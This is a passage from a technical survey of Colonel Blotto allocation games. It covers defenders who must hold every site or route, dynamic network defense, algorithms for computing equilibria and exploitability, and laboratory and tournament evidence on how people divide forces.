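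If both players have the same budget, a player who is unsure how ties will count has a reason to use every amount from 0 to 2m equally often. When the number of sites is even and the units divide equally among them, only strategies with these frequencies remain in equilibrium under every tie rule that gives each player close to half of a tied site's value.

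## When every site or every segment of a route must hold

In the games so far, each site has counted separately, so a player who loses one keeps the rest. But some systems, such as pipelines, fail as soon as any part fails. In the games below, Blue, the defender, must hold every site to succeed, while Red needs to take only one. Kovenock and Roberson illustrate this imbalance with the IRA's statement "We only have to be lucky once," issued after its bombing of a Brighton hotel failed to kill Margaret Thatcher, who was staying there.

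### The defender's chance when budgets hold on average

Paarporn and Marden give the solution for the Lotto version of this game. Blue holds all n sites with probability

X/(2nY) if X is below nY, and 1 − nY/(2X) otherwise.

With 12 units against 8 on four sites, this is 12/64, or 0.1875. If the four sites counted separately, Blue would expect to win 2⅔ of them.

The derivation has one argument for each side. In the example, Red picks one site at random and sends it an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 16, which averages 8. Each unit Blue places at a site then adds at most 1/4 × 1/16 = 1/64 to Blue's chance of holding every site, so 12 units give Blue at most a 12/64 chance.

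Blue can reach this figure. With probability 3/8, it sends every site the same amount, drawn uniformly between 0 and 16. Otherwise it sends nothing. It uses 32 units on average when it defends, and so 12 overall. Only Red's largest attack matters, because all the sites have the same defence. An attack of y units succeeds with probability 5/8 + (3/8)(y/16), which averages at most 0.8125 when Red can use 8 units on average.

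When Blue abandons any site, it must abandon all four. If it decided separately for each site, Red could send a token force to every site, and Blue would survive only when it happened to defend all four, about 2% of the time.

When X is at least nY, Blue always defends. It draws an amount uniformly between 0 and 2X/n and sends that same amount to every site, so each unit Red sends adds at most n/(2X) to the chance of a breach. Red can breach with probability nY/(2X) by attacking one random site with probability nY/X, using an amount drawn the same way, and otherwise staying away.

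Blue's chance is the same as in a standard Lotto game against an opponent with n times Red's budget. Blue must therefore increase its force in proportion to the number of sites to keep the same chance. The formula is the same as the one Paarporn and colleagues found for a defender who must match the attacker in every type of force, with sites in place of types.

### Why a fixed budget gives a different answer

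At X = nY, or 32 units in the example, the formula gives Blue a chance of only 1/2, although that force would be exactly enough for full coverage if budgets were fixed. The chance is lower here because the Lotto attacker can exceed its 8 units in some draws, and against 32 units it sends more than 8 to its target half the time.

The next table compares the two versions for a Red with 8 units and four sites.

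| Blue's budget | Blue's chance, budgets on average | Blue's chance, fixed budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.188 | At most 0.167 |
| 31 | 0.484 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 64 | 0.75 | 1 |

The Lotto game understates Blue's chance when Blue is close to full coverage and overstates it when Blue is weak. With 8 fixed units, Blue could hold every site only by matching Red's allocation exactly, which Red prevents by randomising. In the Lotto game, Blue can use fewer units some of the time and defend every site strongly at other times.

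The bound for 12 units comes from a Red strategy that mixes concentrated and divided attacks. Red chooses with equal probability among six allocations: the four that send all 8 units to one site, and the two divided attacks (3.5, 3.5, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3.5, 3.5). Blue would need more than 12 units to hold against any two of these, so it can survive at most one of the six. If Red always attacked a single site, Blue could survive a quarter of the time by sending 8 units to a random site. Concentrating everything on one site is optimal for Red in the Lotto game, but not always when budgets are fixed.

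With two sites, the fixed-budget game is already solved. Blue always wins at least one site if it spends everything, so maximising the number of sites it wins is the same as maximising its chance of holding both. By tossing a coin between (8, 4) and (4, 8), Blue holds both with probability 0.5, compared with 0.375 in the Lotto game.

The choice of model matters most when estimating how much force is enough. Under the Lotto formula, a defender needs 160 units for a 90% chance of holding four sites against 8 units. If Red's budget is fixed, 32 units guarantee that all four hold. As in the standard game, the Lotto figure is relevant only if players can save force from one round to the next.

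Limiting each Lotto attack to Red's 8 units only partly fixes the problem. Blue's chance becomes X/(nY) up to full coverage, which correctly reaches 1 at 32 units. But at 12 units it gives 0.375, more than twice what Blue can achieve with a fixed budget, because Blue can still sometimes send 32 units by sending fewer at other times.

### Routes and spare routes

A road made of several segments is open only if Blue holds all of them. Engineers say such segments are in series. A second road to the same destination is in parallel with the first, so Red must cut both to block Blue.

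Suppose there are two routes of two segments each, and Blue needs one complete route. In the Lotto game with 12 units for Blue and 8 for Red, Blue picks a route at random, sends the same amount to both of its segments, and leaves the other route empty. The amount is drawn uniformly between 0 and 12. Red sends nothing a third of the time. Otherwise it picks one segment on each route and sends the same amount to both, also drawn uniformly between 0 and 12.

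Blue keeps a route open with probability 2/3, because its route survives whenever Red stays away and half the time when Red attacks. Red cannot do better, because only its larger attack on each route matters. Each unit in such an attack has a 1/2 chance of falling on the route Blue is defending, where it adds 1/12 to the probability of cutting the route. Red's 8 units therefore succeed with probability at most 8 × 1/2 × 1/12 = 1/3. A similar count shows that Blue can't do better either. With only one of these routes, Blue would keep it open with probability 0.375.

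Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, solve a large family of such networks. Their players buy force at a constant cost instead of having budgets, but the strategies carry over to the Lotto game. For parallel routes, the players swap roles, because Red is now the one who must succeed everywhere. If route j has s_j segments, let

R = 1/s_1 + 1/s_2 + …,

with one term for each route. Blue's chance is then the same as in a contest for a single site in which Blue has RX units and Red has Y. The table applies this to 12 units against 8.

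| Layout | R | Blue's chance of keeping a route open |
|---|---|---|
| One route of four segments | 1/4 | 0.188 |
| One route of two segments | 1/2 | 0.375 |
| Two routes, of two and three segments | 5/6 | 0.6 |
| Two routes of two segments | 1 | 0.667 |
| Three routes of two segments | 3/2 | 0.778 |

When the routes differ in length, Blue defends the shorter one more often. If one has two segments and the other three, Blue defends the shorter one three times in five.

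When budgets are fixed, Blue needs as much force to be certain of keeping a route open with a spare route as without one. On two routes of two segments each, Red can cut both by sending slightly more than Blue has at the weaker segment of each. Those two segments hold at most half of Blue's force, so Blue needs 16 units to be safe from Red's 8, the same as on one route. The spare helps when Blue has less than that. With 12 units, Blue can choose with equal probability among (6, 6, 0, 0), (4, 4, 2, 2), (2, 2, 4, 4) and (0, 0, 6, 6), where the first two numbers are for the first route. Any attack of 8 units cuts both routes in at most one of the four cases, so Blue keeps a route open at least three times in four, compared with half the time on a single route.

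### Crossings and bottlenecks

Now suppose Blue can switch between the two routes at the halfway point. It then needs one of the two first segments and one of the two second segments, so it has four ways through instead of two. In the Lotto game, Blue's chance is still 2/3. Red can attack either both first segments or both second segments, and winning either pair stops all traffic with or without the crossing. Even without the crossing, Red could do no better by using other attacks as well.

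A cut is a set of sites whose loss stops all traffic, and it is minimal if Red needs every site in it to do so. Kovenock and Roberson (2015) find that in every equilibrium of their network game, the attacker randomly chooses one minimal cut to attack.

When a route has successive stages, each stage with m parallel segments adds 1/m to what Kovenock and Roberson treat as the defender's exposure. Blue's chance of keeping the route open is the same as its chance of holding a single site when Red's budget is multiplied by the total exposure. Suppose a supply line has two bridges side by side and then a single road. Its exposure is 1/2 + 1 = 3/2, so Red's 8 units count as 12 against Blue's 12, and the line survives half the time. Red attacks the road two-thirds of the time and both bridges the rest of the time.

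A third bridge would raise Blue's chance only to 0.556, because the road remains a bottleneck. A second road would raise it to 0.667.

Paarporn and Marden note that their 2024 paper with Aghajan on extension theorems for Lotto games builds solutions for many other networks from the same parts. For example, a defender may need to secure one complete path through a communication network while the attacker tries to block every path.

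### Partial success and majorities

A network may keep some of its value after losing links. In *The Defense of Networked Targets in General Lotto games*, Aghajan, Paarporn and Marden (2023) study a defender who wants to keep as many links as possible and keeps a link only by holding the sites at both ends. They solve the game for bipartite networks, in which the sites form two groups and every link runs from one group to the other. Blue's expected share of the links is the same on every such network. A single link is one of these networks, so Blue's share of 0.375 with 12 units against 8 also applies to a bipartite network with hundreds of links.

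The number of links makes no difference because Red can attack every link at exactly one end. It picks one of the two groups at random and attacks each of that group's sites in proportion to the number of links there. Red can't do this on a triangle, where it must attack two corners to threaten all three links and so wastes some force on the link between them. For networks that are not bipartite, Aghajan and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on the value, and the lower bound is the bipartite value. Their results suggest that better-connected networks are easier to defend.

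A player may also need only a majority of the sites. According to Paarporn and Marden, formulas for equilibrium strategies exist only for three sites, and work on larger contests such as the US electoral college relies mostly on algorithms. A test for certain victory is still easy when budgets are fixed. If n is odd and Blue spreads its force evenly, Red needs more than (n + 1)X/(2n) units to take a majority. Blue is therefore safe when

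X ≥ 2nY/(n + 1).

On three sites, Blue needs 12 units against Red's 8. Blue never needs more than twice Red's budget, however many sites there are, but holding all n sites takes n times Red's budget.

In 1981 Martin Shubik and Robert Weber proposed a general way to describe such objectives by assigning a value to every possible set of surviving sites. Only the full set has value when every site must hold, while a set's value is the sum of its sites' values when the objective is to count sites.

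### When a small margin no longer decides a site

Red's concentration on one site in the Lotto game depends on the rule that the larger force always wins. Kovenock and Roberson contrast their result with a 2007 paper by Clark and Konrad that uses the lottery rule instead. In that paper, the attacker does best to attack every site.

The running example gives the same result with fixed budgets. If Blue sends 3 units to each site and Red sends 2, Blue holds each site with probability 3/(3 + 2), or 0.6, and all four with probability 0.6⁴, or 0.13. If Red sent all 8 units to one site instead, Blue would hold everything with probability 3/11, or 0.27. Red gains by spreading out because each further unit at the same site adds less to its chance of winning there. Predicting a single concentrated attack is therefore risky when the modeller is unsure how decisive a small advantage is. In the experiment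 in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, though, attackers often chose a single target even under the lottery rule.

### Forces that must move along a network

All the games so far end after one allocation. A defender who must hold every site day after day has a harder task because its forces take time to move. But the attacker's forces also take time to move, which gives the defender an advantage if it can see where they are.

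*Dynamic Defender-Attacker Blotto Game* (Shishika, Guan and colleagues, 2021) models this on a map of sites joined by links, some of which may be one-way. Red places its force first, and Blue places its own after seeing Red's placement. They then take turns moving, starting with Red, and each unit can travel along at most one link per turn. A unit can stay where it is only if the map allows waiting there. Red wins as soon as it has more force than Blue at any site after its own move.

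To survive Red's next move, Blue must have at least as much force at each site as Red could move there. This is the same requirement as in the full-coverage test, except that it counts only the Red units within reach of each site. Each Red unit counts once for every site it can reach, so Blue needs a total force of at least Y times the largest number of sites within one move of any single place on the map.

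The next table shows what this means for four sites when Red has 8 units and forces can wait anywhere.

| Map | Sites Red can reach from one place | Force Blue needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ring with one-way links | 2 | 16 |
| Ring with two-way links | 3 | 24 |
| Every site linked to every other | 4 | 32 |

Shishika and colleagues prove that twice Red's force is enough on a one-way ring, however many sites it has. If Red is all in one place, Blue keeps 8 units there and 8 at the next site, and moves both groups forward when Red moves. On a two-way ring, Blue also keeps 8 units at the site on Red's other side and shifts all three groups in the direction Red moves. Blue needs full coverage, or 32 units, if every site is one move from every other, or if it cannot see where Red is on either ring.

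Force that is enough for the next move may not be enough for the one after. In an example with five sites, Red can reach at most three from any place, but Blue needs at least four times Red's force to avoid losing in two moves. Suppose Blue has only three times Red's force. When Red is at the first site, Blue must put a third of its force at a distant one. Red then moves to the second site, where it threatens three others, and that distant force cannot reach any of them in time.

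*Dynamic Adversarial Resource Allocation* (Guan, Shishika and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for calculating the exact force Blue needs. For each position of Red, the method starts with the Blue allocations that survive Red's next move. It then repeatedly removes those from which Blue could not answer every possible move with another surviving allocation. If the sets stop shrinking before they are empty, any allocation left in them lets Blue hold out indefinitely. Blue's requirement is the smallest total force among the allocations left for Red's most dangerous starting position.

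The calculation can treat Red's force as a single group because Guan and colleagues prove that Red gains nothing by splitting it. Blue can divide its own force in the same proportions and answer each part separately. In the one-shot game with fixed budgets, Red sometimes gains by dividing its force because it cannot see where Blue is weak. Here Red sees Blue's allocation before moving and can send everything to the weakest site within reach.

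Small changes to the map can greatly change the force Blue needs. On a one-way ring of five sites where forces must keep moving, Blue needs only as much force as Red, because it always knows where Red will go next. Making one link two-way raises the requirement to five times Red's force. Making the neighbouring link two-way as well lowers it to four times. Letting forces wait at one particular site, instead of changing the second link, lowers it from five times to three. Extra links give Red more choices but also help Blue reposition, so the number of links is a poor guide to how hard a network is to defend.

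The method also works when Blue has to protect only certain key sites, such as the entrances to a base. The 2022 paper *Path Defense in Dynamic Defender-Attacker Blotto Games (dDAB) with Limited Information* applies a similar model to a road, treated as a fixed path through a larger network. Blue must hold every point on the path and move before it knows where Red will go.

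## Computing a strategy and checking how far it can be exploited

The formulas so far don't cover many games, especially those with unequal sites, whole units and several restrictions at once. A computer can solve most of these, and it can also test a plan that someone drew up by hand.

The standard way to solve a constant-sum game is to list every allocation and solve a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Blue's program has one variable for the probability of each of its own allocations and one inequality for each of Red's. The running example is easy to solve because it has only 455 variables and 165 inequalities, but 100 units can be allocated among ten sites in about four trillion ways, which makes this method impossible.

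### Mixed strategies as flows

Behnezhad, Dehghani and colleagues (2016), in *Faster and Simpler Algorithm for Optimal Strategies of Blotto Game*, avoid listing every allocation by building allocations one site at a time. They draw a network with one layer of nodes before the first site and another after each site. Each node represents the force Blue has used so far, and an edge between neighbouring layers represents the amount Blue sends to the site between them. Every path from 0 in the first layer to 12 in the last is one allocation. For example, (3, 3, 3, 3) is the path through 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12.

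A mixed strategy is a flow of total size 1 through the network. If Blue plays an allocation one time in three, a third of the flow follows that allocation's path. Suppose Blue draws (1, 5), (3, 3) or (5, 1) with equal probability for the first two sites and draws again from the same pairs for the other two, as in the whole-unit solution with split ties. The flow splits equally among nodes 1, 3 and 5, rejoins at node 6, and splits equally again among nodes 7, 9 and 11.

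The flow doesn't record which first half went with which second half, but this doesn't affect expected payoffs, which depend only on the marginal distributions. To turn a flow back into a strategy, the computer picks a path that carries flow, removes as much flow as that path can carry, and repeats until none is left. Here it can finish with three allocations, (1, 5, 1, 5), (3, 3, 3, 3) and (5, 1, 5, 1), each with probability 1/3, which do as well as the nine that Blue started with.

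Let f_i(a, b) be the flow at site i from node a to node b, and v_i the site's value. When ties go to Blue, the program for Blue's strategy works as follows:

1. A flow of size 1 leaves node 0, no flow is negative, and the flow into each intermediate node equals the flow out of it.
2. The probability p_i(x) that Blue sends x units to site i is the sum of f_i(a, a + x) over all a.
3. Red's expected gain from sending y units to site i is W_i(y) = v_i[p_i(0) + … + p_i(y − 1)].
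4. Let D_i(b) stand for the most Red can win at the first i sites with b units. Set D_0 to zero and require D_i(b) ≥ D_{i−1}(a) + W_i(b − a) for every a up to b.
5. Minimise D_n(Y), the most Red can win in the whole game.

The fourth step is the dynamic program for a best reply, written as inequalities, so the program finds Blue's strategy and Red's best reply to it at the same time. Swapping the players' roles gives Red's strategy.

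With 100 units on ten sites, the network has about 41,000 usable edges. In general, the numbers of variables and constraints both grow in proportion to the number of sites times the square of the number of units. Behnezhad and colleagues prove that no linear program describing all the optimal strategies can always do with fewer constraints, apart from a constant factor. Their times, on a dual-core machine with 8 GB of memory, include these:

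| Sites | Units on each side | Constraints | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 3,595 | 4 seconds |
| 10 | 30 | 7,320 | 31 seconds |
| 20 | 20 | 6,535 | 46 seconds |
| 20 | 30 | 13,210 | 9 minutes |

Solving time depends on more than the size of the program. With 20 sites, the program for 20 units against 30 took only 39 seconds to solve, although it has nearly twice as many constraints as the one for 20 against 20.

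The first polynomial-time method came from *From Duels to Battlefields* (2016), by Ahmadinejad, Dehghani and colleagues. They described a strategy using only its marginal probabilities. This takes few variables but exponentially many constraints, because most tables of probabilities don't come from any strategy that respects the budget. They solved the resulting program with the ellipsoid method, which requires only a procedure for finding a violated constraint, not a full list of constraints. Behnezhad and colleagues put the running time at N¹²n⁴ for N units and n sites, while *Sampling Equilibria* (2022), by Beaglehole, Hopkins and colleagues, puts it at N¹³n¹⁴. For 100 units and ten sites, these come to 10²⁸ and 10⁴⁰ steps, so the method is impractical on either estimate. The flow program has more variables, one for each edge, but far fewer constraints.

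### Caps and site-count limits

To impose a cap of c units, the modeller deletes every edge that represents more than c units. To impose a minimum garrison, the modeller deletes every edge that represents fewer units than the minimum. Caps can differ by site because each site has its own edges. Caps make Blue's program smaller, since a cap on Blue removes variables and a cap on Red removes inequalities from the fourth step.

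With a limit on how many sites a player can enter, each node needs a second number to count the sites entered so far, because the force used doesn't determine that count. An edge that assigns no force leaves the count unchanged, any other edge raises it by one, and no edge may take it past the limit. A limit of three makes the network for 100 units and ten sites about three times as large. A restricted player may also be unable to use its whole budget, so the modeller should let paths end at any node in the last layer.

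The next table gives the solutions for 12 units against 8 on four sites, in whole units with ties going to Blue.

| Restriction on Red | Blue's expected sites |
|---|---|
| None | 2.86 |
| At most two sites | 2.86 |
| Cap of 5 | 2.93 |
| Cap of 4 | 3.20 |
| At most one site | 3.25 |
| Cap of 4 and at most two sites | 3.50 |
| Cap of 3 | 4 |

At a cap of 4, Blue's best strategy is to send (4, 4, 4, 0) units with probability 0.4, (4, 4, 3, 1) with probability 0.4 and (4, 4, 2, 2) with probability 0.2, assigned to the sites in random order. Each unit Red sends to a site adds a tenth to its chance of winning there, so Red wins 0.8 of a site on average with its 8 units. Limiting Red to two sites doesn't reduce what it can win when units are whole, but it does when force is divisible. With whole units, Red can pick two sites at random, send one of them from 1 to 7 units, with each number equally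 likely, and send the rest to the other. Blue then wins at most 2 + 12/14 sites on average with its 12 units.

The same program covers site values, head starts and uniform effectiveness rates, because these change only the gains W_i. It can also handle spending costs. *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs* adds each player's costs to the other's payoff, which makes the game zero-sum without changing anyone's incentives, since no player controls the opponent's costs. Unspent units then go to one extra site. Any equilibrium strategy of one player still forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other, but the payoffs can differ between equilibria. In the paper's example, with two units each, two sites and a cost of 1 per unit, one equilibrium has both players spend nothing and score 0, and another has both send one unit to each site and score −2.

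Computing a strategy is harder when there are several types of force. If each player has 20 units of a single type to divide among ten sites, the number of constraints is on the order of 4,000. With 20 units of each of two types, it is on the order of 1.6 million. The problem is harder still when individual units differ, such as a submarine that is useful at one site and a tank that is useful at another. Dehghani, Saleh and colleagues prove in *Computational Analyses of the Electoral College* that finding a best reply is then NP-hard, even against a single known allocation, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Even a rough approximation is hard to find, so they settle for strategies that may use each unit more than once.

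### Other methods

The flow program requires payoffs that add up across sites, so it doesn't apply when a player needs a majority, because the joint distribution then matters. Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński use the double oracle method, which starts with one allocation per player and solves that small game. It then adds each player's best reply to the game, solves it again, and repeats until neither player can do better by switching to a new allocation.

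Each round also gives bounds on the value. Suppose the running example starts with (3, 3, 3, 3) against (2, 2, 2, 2), with sites assigned at random. Red adds (4, 4, 0, 0), and Blue answers with (4, 4, 4, 0). If play is limited to these four allocations, the optimal mix for Blue uses (3, 3, 3, 3) one time in five, and the optimal mix for Red uses (2, 2, 2, 2) three times in five. Blue then wins 3.2 sites on average. Blue could raise this to 3.6 by playing (4, 4, 2, 2) against Red's mix, and Red could lower it to 2.4 by playing (5, 1, 1, 1) against Blue's. The true value, 2.86, lies between these bounds, and further rounds narrow them.

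In majority contests, even finding the best reply is NP-hard, so Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński sped up the search. They calculate the payoff for two randomly matched sets of piles by counting the ways to place rooks on a chessboard so that none attacks another. They also skip any reply with a pile more than one unit larger than the opponent's largest. With 25 units per player and 20 sites, their method was more than 80 times as fast as computing every payoff when the aim was to win a majority of sites, and more than 300 times as fast when the aim was to win more sites than the opponent. The method may still need many rounds, and it isn't guaranteed to run in polynomial time.

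**Learning by repeated play.** When units far outnumber sites, even the flow network becomes large. Beaglehole and colleagues use multiplicative weights, a method in which the computer repeatedly plays both sides and gives more weight to allocations that would have done well in earlier rounds. The average play approaches an equilibrium. An allocation's weight is a product of one factor per site, so dynamic programming can draw allocations with nearly the right probabilities without listing them all.

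For a fixed total value at stake, the time bound grows with n⁴(log N)⁴/ε⁶, where ε is the error. Doubling the number of units, N, therefore adds little to the bound, but halving the error multiplies it by 64. When N is at most on the order of n², a second version's bound grows with Nn²/ε², so halving the error only quadruples it. The method also works with more than two players or payoffs that don't add up to a constant, but in those cases it finds only a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the players' choices may be coordinated.

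If force is divisible and no site holds more than Y/(2X) of the total value, the marginal distributions are known and only a coupling has to be computed. *An algorithmic solution to the Blotto game using multi-marginal couplings* reduces the problem to four random amounts, divides their ranges into small intervals, and repeatedly rescales a table of joint probabilities until it has the right marginals. This takes on the order of n² + 1/ε⁴ steps, ignoring logarithms. Bichler and Ghosh's couplings are exact and take only about n steps per draw, so they are the better choice. Boix-Adserà and colleagues sample efficiently in certain symmetric games with more than two players.

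When some site exceeds the limit, Bichler and Ghosh give a different algorithm that works for any budgets and any site values, as long as the players agree on the values. It finds an ε-equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain more than a fraction ε of the total value by switching strategies. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on its running time for ten sites is about 10⁷ operations at ε = 0.1 and 10¹² at ε = 0.01. The algorithm proves that a theoretically efficient method exists, but the bounds don't suggest that it would be quick at high accuracy.

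### When each site contains its own game

After sending force to a site, a defender may still have to decide how to use it there. In *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (Afiouni, Černý and colleagues, 2025), the players allocate their forces and then choose an action at each site, without seeing each other's allocation. The payoff at a site depends on both players' actions and on how much force each sent there.

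They consider two objectives. One is the total expected payoff, as in the usual game. The other is the expected payoff at the worst site, which the defender wants to raise and the attacker wants to lower. The next table shows when they prove that an equilibrium exists.

| Force and objective | Both players allocate | Only the defender allocates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole units, total | Always | Always |
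| Whole units, worst site | Not always | Always |
| Divisible, total | Not always | If payoffs are proportional to force |
| Divisible, worst site | Not always | If payoffs vary continuously with force |

In the rows for divisible force, each player chooses one fixed allocation, and only the actions at the sites can be random. These rows therefore don't contradict the earlier equilibria, in which players randomise their allocations. They also don't cover the winner-take-all rule, under which payoffs jump when one side overtakes the other.

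Under the worst-site objective, a game may have no equilibrium. In a small example, an attacker and a defender each send one unit to one of two sites, and the defender holds a site unless the attacker is there alone. If the defender commits to choosing a site by coin toss, the attacker can always go to the first site, and the defender then holds that site only half the time. If the attacker commits to a coin toss, the defender can toss one too and hold each site three times in four. The defender can guarantee at most 1/2, but the attacker can't keep the defender below 3/4, so there is no equilibrium. Randomising hurts the attacker here because it spreads the damage over both sites, and only the worst one counts.

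The worst-site objective also differs from the probability that every site holds. If both players toss coins in this example, each site holds with probability 3/4, but the probability that both sites hold is only 1/2.

When forces come in whole units, Afiouni and colleagues extend the flow program by splitting the flow for each amount at a site among the possible actions. This gives a linear program of polynomial size for the total payoff, and another for the payoff at the worst site when only the defender allocates force. When force is divisible and the objective is the payoff at the worst site, they use a simpler procedure that repeatedly finds the worst site and moves some force towards it. This procedure reaches the defender's best allocation if payoffs rise with the defender's force and don't change too abruptly.

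The first experiment compared the linear program with a learning method in a game where each player won a site with probability equal to their share of the force there, and either player could double the stakes. The learning method stopped once the two players' possible gains totaled less than 0.002, on a scale where the site values total 1.

| Size of the two players' strategy descriptions | Linear program | Learning |
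|---|---|---|
| 281,000 and 92,000 | 80 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 1 million and 262,000 | 90 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 12.6 million and 2.05 million | No result after 7 hours | 2.6 hours |

The linear program is fast and exact for small games, so learning, which leaves a small error, is worth using only when the program gets large. The worst-site experiments were much smaller. They used 20 units on five sites in randomly generated games and 10 units on three sites in a security example. The procedure came close to the best result in all the random games and converged in the security example.

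### Measuring a plan's weakness

A plan's exploitability is how much more the opponent gets by playing the best reply to it than in equilibrium. Measuring it doesn't require knowing how the plan was found, since dynamic programming gives the best reply, subject to any limits.

Bichler and Ghosh show that when force is divisible and the plan uses finitely many amounts, the opponent only needs to consider matching one of those amounts or sending slightly more. The opponent has enough force to send slightly more whenever the amounts to be beaten add up to less than its budget.

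For example, when Blue wins ties, its best whole-unit strategy assigns each whole number of units from 0 to 6 equally often at each site. Against this strategy, Red can win at most 1.14 sites on average with whole units, but if Red can divide its force, the allocation (1.25, 2.25, 2.25, 2.25) wins 1.57. Red wins 1.33 at equilibrium when forces are divisible, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.24 of a site.

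Rounding a solution for divisible force is safer. Bichler and Ghosh prove that if each site's probability of receiving at most a given amount changes by no more than δ, the payoff changes by at most δ times the total value. If Blue draws each amount uniformly between 0 and 6 and rounds it down to a multiple of 0.1, δ is 1/60, so Red can gain at most 0.07 of a site.

If the value of the game is unknown, any strategy for the opponent gives an upper limit on the exploitability. The earlier check of (3, 3, 3, 3) against 5, 3, 0 and 0 units in random order, for example, already limits the even spread's exploitability to one site. The exact loss depends on the rules:

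| Game | Red's best result against (3, 3, 3, 3) | Red's equilibrium result | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisible force | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Whole units | 2 | 1.14 | 0.86 |
| Whole units, Red limited to one site | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Whole units, cap of 4 on Red | 2 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Whole units, cap of 4 and at most two sites | 2 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Whole units, cap of 3 on Red | 0 | 0 | 0 |

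With divisible force, the even spread gives up a sixth of the total value. A cap of 4 units per site makes it a worse choice, because Red can still win two sites with (4, 4, 0, 0), while a better strategy for Blue would now hold Red to 0.8. Lowering the cap to 3 makes the even spread optimal.

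## How people divide forces and when to depart from equilibrium

An equilibrium strategy guarantees a player the value of the game against any opponent. But real opponents have habits, and a player who knows those habits can often win more. Experiments show which habits are common and how much a player can gain by exploiting them.

### Unequal budgets in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2011), 128 students divided tokens among eight boxes. The stronger player had 200 tokens and the weaker had 120. Everyone played 15 rounds in which the player with more tokens in a box won it, and 15 under the lottery rule, in which that player only had better odds of winning it. Half the students met a randomly chosen opponent each round, and half kept the same opponent throughout.

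When the larger force wins each box, the stronger player's equilibrium amounts are uniform between 0 and 50 tokens. The weaker player leaves each box empty 40% of the time and otherwise draws from the same range. The students played close to this equilibrium. Only 0.5% of their amounts exceeded 50 tokens, and the weaker players left some boxes empty while the stronger ones usually covered them all. The stronger players won 71% of the boxes, close to the predicted 70%. Both sides chose very small and moderately large amounts more often than predicted.

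Under the lottery rule, the stronger players won 64% of the boxes, compared with a predicted 62.5%. In equilibrium under this rule, players split their forces evenly across the boxes, but they sent exactly the equilibrium amount to a box less than half the time, even in the last five rounds.

The close match in payoffs is weaker evidence for equilibrium play than it seems, because the weaker players could have divided their tokens very differently and scored the same on average. If the stronger player's amounts are uniform between 0 and 50, each token the weaker player sends wins a fiftieth of a box on average. Its 120 tokens then win an average of 30% of the boxes however it divides them, as long as no box gets more than 50.

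Equilibrium also requires each round's draw to be independent of the last, but players' choices were not. The next table shows how often players sent a box the same amount as in the previous round when the larger force won. The last column shows the rate that independent equilibrium draws would give.

| Player | Changing opponents | Same opponent | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 52% | 18% | About 1% |
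| Weaker | 36% | 24% | About 16% |

Students whose opponents changed also tended to send more to a box they had just won, which Chowdhury and colleagues call the "hot box" effect. The effect disappeared when the opponent stayed the same. Repeating amounts did not noticeably lower payoffs against changing opponents, who had little chance to spot the pattern. Against a fixed opponent, players who varied their amounts more earned higher payoffs. Since people randomise poorly by hand, a player who needs independent draws is better off using dice or a computer.

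### What wins in large tournaments

People who play only once are further from equilibrium. In *Multi-Dimensional Iterative Reasoning in Action*, Arad and Rubinstein collected entries for their game of 120 troops and six fields from 4,605 students in 25 countries and 1,928 readers of an Israeli business newspaper.

Arad and Rubinstein argue that people decide on a few features of their entry separately because there are about 250 million possible entries. One feature is the number of fields to reinforce with more than 20 troops. The even split comes to mind first. A player who expects it can give up one field and send 24 troops to each of the other five, and a player who expects that can send 30 to each of four. Students who reinforced four or five fields typically took about three minutes to decide, while those who split evenly typically took less than two.

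| Fields with more than 20 troops | Share of students | Average fields won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 2.24 |
| 1 | 12% | 1.73 |
| 2 | 19% | 2.59 |
| 3 | 22% | 2.95 |
| 4 | 26% | 3.08 |
| 5 | 8% | 3.15 |

The equilibrium strategy that uses every amount from 0 to 40 with equal frequency averages 2.93 fields won in equilibrium and at least that many against any entry. The 43% of students who reinforced two fields or fewer averaged fewer than 2.93.

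The other two features are the last digit of each amount and the order of the fields. Among the students, 62% of amounts ended in zero, so one extra troop often won a field. Players also favoured the middle fields and left the first and last empty about twice as often.

The same entry, (2, 31, 31, 31, 23, 2), won among both the students and the newspaper readers, with average scores of 3.83 and 3.77, both about 30% above the equilibrium guarantee. Its success in both groups suggests that the habits it exploited are common. But an opponent who foresaw this entry could play (3, 32, 32, 32, 18, 3) and win five of the six fields.

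Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, ran experimental tournaments in autumn 2025. Players divided 100 campaign trips among nine states and needed a majority of the states to win a match. The first tournament had 205 valid entries. The winner, (4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5, 13), scored 166 points in 204 matches, with a draw worth half a point. Entries with more than 11 trips in exactly five states scored about 34 points more than near-even entries, after adjusting for the players' backgrounds.

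Dagaev and colleagues attribute this success to combining five strong states with small forces elsewhere. Their statistical analysis counts only the strong states, so the evidence for the small forces comes mainly from the leading entries. The winning entry in a 1990 tournament that Arad and Rubinstein mention fits the same pattern, dividing 100 troops among ten fields by alternating 17 and 3.

Human participants barely changed their entries when language models joined the later tournaments, even in the one where models supplied half the entries. In that tournament, people won an average of 4.63 states per match and the models won 4.37. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so newer, stronger ones may do better.

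### Sites that stand out

People also send extra force to sites that catch the eye. Chowdhury, Kovenock and colleagues (2021), in *Focality and Asymmetry in Multi-battle Contests*, tested this with 320 participants, four boxes and the lottery rule, under which each player in equilibrium divides its budget in proportion to the boxes' values. Participants did this on average when all four boxes looked the same and had the same value. When one box had a black circle instead of a white one, participants sent it about 9% more than the equilibrium amount, although the colour had no effect on payoffs. When one box was worth 16.5 points and the others 14.5, they sent it about 17% more than its higher value justified. They sent too little to a box worth less than the others.

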